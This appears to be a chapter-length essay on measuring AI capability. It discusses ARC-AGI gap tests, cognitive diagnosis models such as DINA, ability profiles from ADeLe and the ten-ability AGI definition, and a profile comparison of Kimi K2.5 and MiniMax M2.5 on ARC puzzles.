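A more serious problem with tests of the remaining gap is that their designers chose tasks that current systems fail, so a low score at launch is almost guaranteed. If a teacher dropped every question a pupil could answer and built the next exam from the rest, the pupil's marks would stay close to zero however much they learned. A score under 1% in March 2026 proved that a gap existed, but it couldn't show how large the gap was compared with everything AI could already do.

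How long each test stays difficult for AI systems may be more informative. ARC-AGI-1 did so for about five years after 2019. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and a year later The Decoder described it as effectively saturated. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its launch, though only with the Provider Adapter. These figures suggest that the gaps are closing faster, although companies also have more money and more reason to close them.

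This criticism applies less to METR, although it also had to add harder tasks when the old ones became too easy for models. This is because METR never named a time horizon at which a model would count as generally intelligent, and it can compare old and new models on the same scale, based on how long tasks take humans.

A series of gap tests also needs an end point, or no result could ever count in AI's favour. Chollet gave one in December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 model did well on ARC-AGI-1. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion is reasonable, although designers might also fail to find such tasks because they had run out of ideas.

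The comparison with humans depends on the tasks being easy for ordinary people, and ARC-AGI-3 barely fits that description, since more than half of the recorded attempts at its public games failed. If most people can't produce the new ideas ARC-AGI-4 will require, a low score will show only that AI falls short of inventive people, and the complaint about moving goalposts will be much harder to answer.

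## Profiles of abilities in place of a single score

A pass mark reduces a set of answers to a yes or no. That may be enough for someone who issues certificates, but a teacher planning lessons needs to know which skills a failing pupil lacks. Education researchers have developed tests that show this, and AI researchers now build similar profiles of their systems.

### From answers to skills

A diagnostic test starts with a table, called a Q-matrix, that lists the skills each item requires. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces the idea to work that Tatsuoka published in 1983. For some subtraction problems the table might look like this, with a 1 for each skill the problem needs:

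| Problem | Subtracting digits | Borrowing | Borrowing across a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 − 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 63 − 29 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 304 − 156 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A statistical model then works backwards from a pupil's answers to the pupil's skills. One of the simplest is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that a pupil needs every skill an item requires, so being excellent at one can't make up for lacking another. The "noisy" part allows for slips by pupils who have all the skills and lucky guesses by those who don't. *Examining DIF in the Context of CDMs When the Q-Matrix Is Misspecified* gives the chance of a right answer as

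P = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Here s is the chance of slipping and g is the chance of guessing correctly. The variable η is 1 if the pupil has all the skills the item needs and 0 otherwise, so P is 1 − s for pupils with all those skills and g for everyone else.

Suppose the chance of slipping is 10%, the chance of guessing correctly is 20%, and a pupil is as likely as not to have the skill. Out of 100 pupils with the skill, 90 will answer correctly, and so will 20 out of 100 without it. Of the 110 right answers, 90 come from pupils with the skill, which is 82%. More answers change the figure:

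| Answers to items that need only this skill | Calculation | Chance that the pupil has the skill |
|---|---|---|
| One right | 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) | 82% |
| Two right | 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.04) | 95% |
| One right, one wrong | 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.16) | 36% |

One right answer and one wrong answer together lower the odds that a pupil has the skill. The right answer multiplies the odds by 4.5, but the wrong one divides them by 8, because pupils with the skill rarely answer incorrectly.

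The Q-matrix matters when items need several skills. If a pupil gets 78 − 25 right and 63 − 29 wrong, the same calculation gives a 72% chance that the pupil can subtract digits and a 22% chance that they can borrow. The mistake mostly lowers the estimate for borrowing, because the correct answer to 78 − 25 is evidence that the pupil can subtract digits.

*Estimation of item parameters and examinees’ mastery probability in each domain* applies DINA to 3,259 candidates' answers to the 360 questions of the Korean medical licensing exam, which covers eight domains. The Q-matrix is usually the weak point, because experts have to write it by hand, and if they leave out a skill, the model will attribute the pupil's mistakes to a different one.

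### Diagnosing 2,765 language models

Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, fitted DINA to the results of 2,765 models on 903 competition maths problems. To draft the Q-matrix, they used software to sort the problems into 28 groups with similar wording and solutions, and treated each group as a skill. They then revised the draft using the models' answers. For a problem about how close a curve comes to the origin, the draft listed only a skill concerning the range of functions. The revision added solving equations, which the solution does require.

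The profiles contain details that an overall score would hide. DeepSeek's models had an average mastery of 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations. But ranking the models by average mastery gave almost the same order as ranking them by plain accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96, so the profiles would have added very little for someone who only wanted to know which model was best at these problems.

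"Mastery" also overstates what the models could do. Models with every skill a problem required were estimated to get it wrong about half the time. The Q-matrix may lack some skills, or the problems within a group may differ too much in difficulty for a yes-or-no skill to describe. When slips are this frequent, a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill. With a 10% chance of slipping and a 20% chance of guessing, one wrong answer lowers the probability that the model has the skill from 50% to 11%. With a 50% chance of slipping and the 15% chance of guessing that Liu and colleagues found, the probability falls only to 37%.

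In simulations with 1,000 items and 15 skills, where the test-takers' true skills were known, the method recovered the complete profile for about 96% of them. With 30 skills, that share fell to between 51% and 61% in the harder simulations, although the method still judged about 98% of individual skills correctly. Doubling the number of items brought the share of complete profiles back above 90%. A detailed profile therefore needs a very long test, even when the data fit the model's assumptions perfectly.

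### Rating items by their demands

A skill can also be a matter of degree. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rate items on 18 scales from 0 to "5 and above". Most of the scales describe abilities or knowledge, such as logical reasoning, natural science or understanding what other people think. A false-belief puzzle might rate 4 for understanding what other people think and 0 for working with quantities.

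The team wrote a rubric for each scale and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, a collection they call ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). On a sample of items, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62% of the items used for this estimate. Filling the test with copies of the hardest items would have lowered its accuracy to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike a general factor or an ability estimated with item response theory.

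The ratings can also show what a benchmark measures. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also requires a good deal of several other abilities, so a low score could come from a lack of knowledge rather than weak reasoning.

If the scales describe real demands, they should help predict which items a system will fail. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using the item ratings and that model's past results. They measured how often the predictor gave a higher chance of success to an item the model solved than to one it failed. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure, and so would using the model's average accuracy as the prediction for every item, because every item would then have the same chance.

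The predictors were right 84% of the time on items from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model the team fine-tuned to predict success from the questions themselves did equally well on familiar tasks, slightly worse on new tasks, at 79%, and much worse on new benchmarks.

This is good evidence that an item's demands help to forecast failure. It is less direct evidence for the ability profiles, because the predictors learned from the item ratings and didn't compare them with the 18 ability estimates. Predictors that used only six of the scales did nearly as well as those that used all of them. The estimates can also mix abilities. When the team calculated a model's science ability at level 4, they removed items that demanded more than level 4 of any other ability, but kept those that demanded exactly level 4. A model that fails one of these items may know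 the science but reason badly.

The scales have no upper limit, but the collection has a limited number of hard items. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1, solved 84% of the collection and still had a fair chance of success at level 5. Measuring today's models would require harder items. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which covers what AI systems tend to do as well as what they can do, still describes the same 16,108 items.

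### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence and scores each out of ten, so a total of 100 would mean AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
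| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests are a list of tasks with examples, not a fixed set of questions. For example, to test memory storage, a grader might ask a system what it discussed with someone the day before. Graders can use the best tests available at the time, which helps avoid contamination, but two graders may reach different totals. The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the much stronger models of 2026 have no official scores.

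Critics have mostly focused on the total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the points lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that gets nine points for speed but can't retain anything from one session to the next, and doubts that anyone should call it generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

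A different formula wouldn't remove the problem. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero, because each scores zero on at least one ability, and this would hide all the progress between them. Tripling the weight of memory storage would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 47.5%. The theory of human intelligence doesn't determine which of these figures is right.

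The zero for memory storage also depends on what counts as part of the system. A model can often compensate with a very long prompt or a search tool, but the paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions" that mask a missing ability. Someone who wants an assistant to remember last week's meeting may not care whether the memory is stored inside the model or outside it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the ten-ability scheme with fixing its list in advance, which prevents anyone from choosing the abilities a system already has and then declaring success. It also notes that the scheme doesn't require abilities to carry over to new conditions. A system could reach 100 points without showing the efficient learning that Chollet considers essential.

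### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from a different list, which has ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

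Their protocol requires private tests, checked by an outside party, with several formats for each faculty. People take the same tests under the same conditions, and the system's profile shows the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. In contrast to *A Definition of AGI*, the team would test a whole system with its built-in tools and give people the same tools.

The framework is still a plan. The paper's only profiles are of imaginary systems, and there are no good tests yet for metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework in March 2026, they launched a hackathon on the competition site Kaggle to build such tests. They acknowledge that researchers still have to show how weakness in a faculty affects practical work.

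The paper describes a system above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of the people would meet this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, about one in 11 would. Most people would therefore have what the paper calls a significant cognitive weakness. Falling below the median on one or more faculties is a useful warning about a system, but it can't show that the system lacks general intelligence.

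### Profiles against pass marks

The main argument for profiles is that systems with the same total score can have very different abilities. If GPT-5's scores for mathematics and memory storage were swapped, its total would still be 57%. The new system would be hopeless as a maths tutor but might be much better at helping with one project for months. Developers could use the two profiles to see what to improve in each system, and customers could see what not to use it for.

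Researchers can also use a system's weaknesses to predict where it will fail, and the ADeLe results on this are encouraging. How much a profile adds to a single score depends on how uneven the systems' abilities are. When abilities rise and fall together, as they did for most of the 2,765 models on the maths problems, a single score gives nearly all the information about rank.

A profile needs more evidence than a total score because each scale needs its own evidence that it measures what it is supposed to. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked models similarly, so separate scores for the two might measure the same ability. On ADeLe, the demand for abstraction correlates above 0.8 with two other demands. An item can still require more of one than another, but the difference is rarely large.

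Splitting up a test also makes each part less reliable. Dividing 100 items into ten scales of ten increases the margin of error for a score of 80% from about eight points to about 25. A 30-point gap between two scales could then easily be due to chance. If a system's true abilities mostly lie within five points or so of its overall average, that average is a better estimate of each ability than the score on the ten items meant to measure it.

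The list of abilities is also a problem, because researchers usually borrow it from studies of people. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that Hendrycks and colleagues started with 16 broad human abilities and excluded six physical or sensory ones. Zhou and colleagues leave out working memory and processing speed, which they consider unhelpful concepts for AI systems, whereas *A Definition of AGI* gives the two a combined 20 of its 100 points. GPT-5 earned seven of those 20 points and scored 57% overall. If the two abilities were left out, its score would have been 62.5%.

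Even when people and machines are tested on the same list of abilities, equal scores mean the same thing only if the tests have measurement invariance, meaning that they measure the same abilities in the same way in both groups. A list of human abilities can also omit abilities that only machines have. Burnell and colleagues mention sensing the surroundings with lasers, and expect to revise their list as other such abilities appear.

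Someone who has to make a decision from a profile still needs a cut-off. A medical board may find a candidate's results in eight domains informative, but it has to grant the licence or refuse it. To do that, the board must decide whether an excellent result in surgery can make up for a poor one in paediatrics. If it can't, each domain needs its own pass mark, and good candidates will fail more often by bad luck, since one poor result is enough.

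So a profile doesn't replace a pass mark. It gives the person who sets one a better choice of what to apply it to.

### Two models and several questions

PotARCin, which will appear at the AI conference NeurIPS this year, provides a real pair of systems for comparison. Its five tests concern different uses of one rule, not different mental faculties. Beger and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, twice each:

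| Task | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the output grid (the ordinary score) | 63.4% | 72.9% |
| Write a program for the rule | 64.5% | 56.6% |
| Judge whether five pairs of grids follow it | 63.5% | 42.4% |
| Invent a pair that follows it | 71.8% | 64.6% |
| Repair a faulty pair | 79.6% | 68.6% |
| Work backwards from an output | 85.8% | 76.6% |
| Pass all five of the new tests | 38.6% | 20.6% |

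MiniMax is the right choice for someone who needs output grids for puzzles like these, because the ordinary score measures exactly the ability to produce them and the rest of the profile is irrelevant to that use.

When checking other people's solutions, MiniMax accepted 31% of the wrong answers that human test-takers had drawn, while Kimi accepted 19%. But MiniMax rejected only 3.7% of correct pairs, compared with Kimi's 6.0%. Kimi is therefore the better choice if accepting a wrong solution would do more harm than rejecting a correct one, and MiniMax is better if the reverse is true. Even the separate score for judging pairs doesn't show this difference. Some of the "wrong" pairs may follow a reasonable rule that the puzzle's designer didn't intend.

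Kimi seems to have a better grasp of the rules, since it did better on all five new tests. It also wrote a correct program about as often as it drew a correct grid, even though the program had to work on many grids, so its low ordinary score may come partly from errors in drawing. However, two of the tests are easier than they sound, because models often invented the simplest example that would pass.

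Whether either model can work on these puzzles unsupervised depends on how many failures are tolerable. If the requirement is 90% on each task, neither model meets it on any task, and the differences between them no longer matter.

Both models may have trained on the public puzzles, so none of these figures shows which would do better on unfamiliar ones. On the 50 puzzles the team made for the study, Kimi passed all five tests 2% of the time and MiniMax 1%. MiniMax again drew more of the output grids, 24% to Kimi's 17%, but with so few puzzles either difference could be due to chance.
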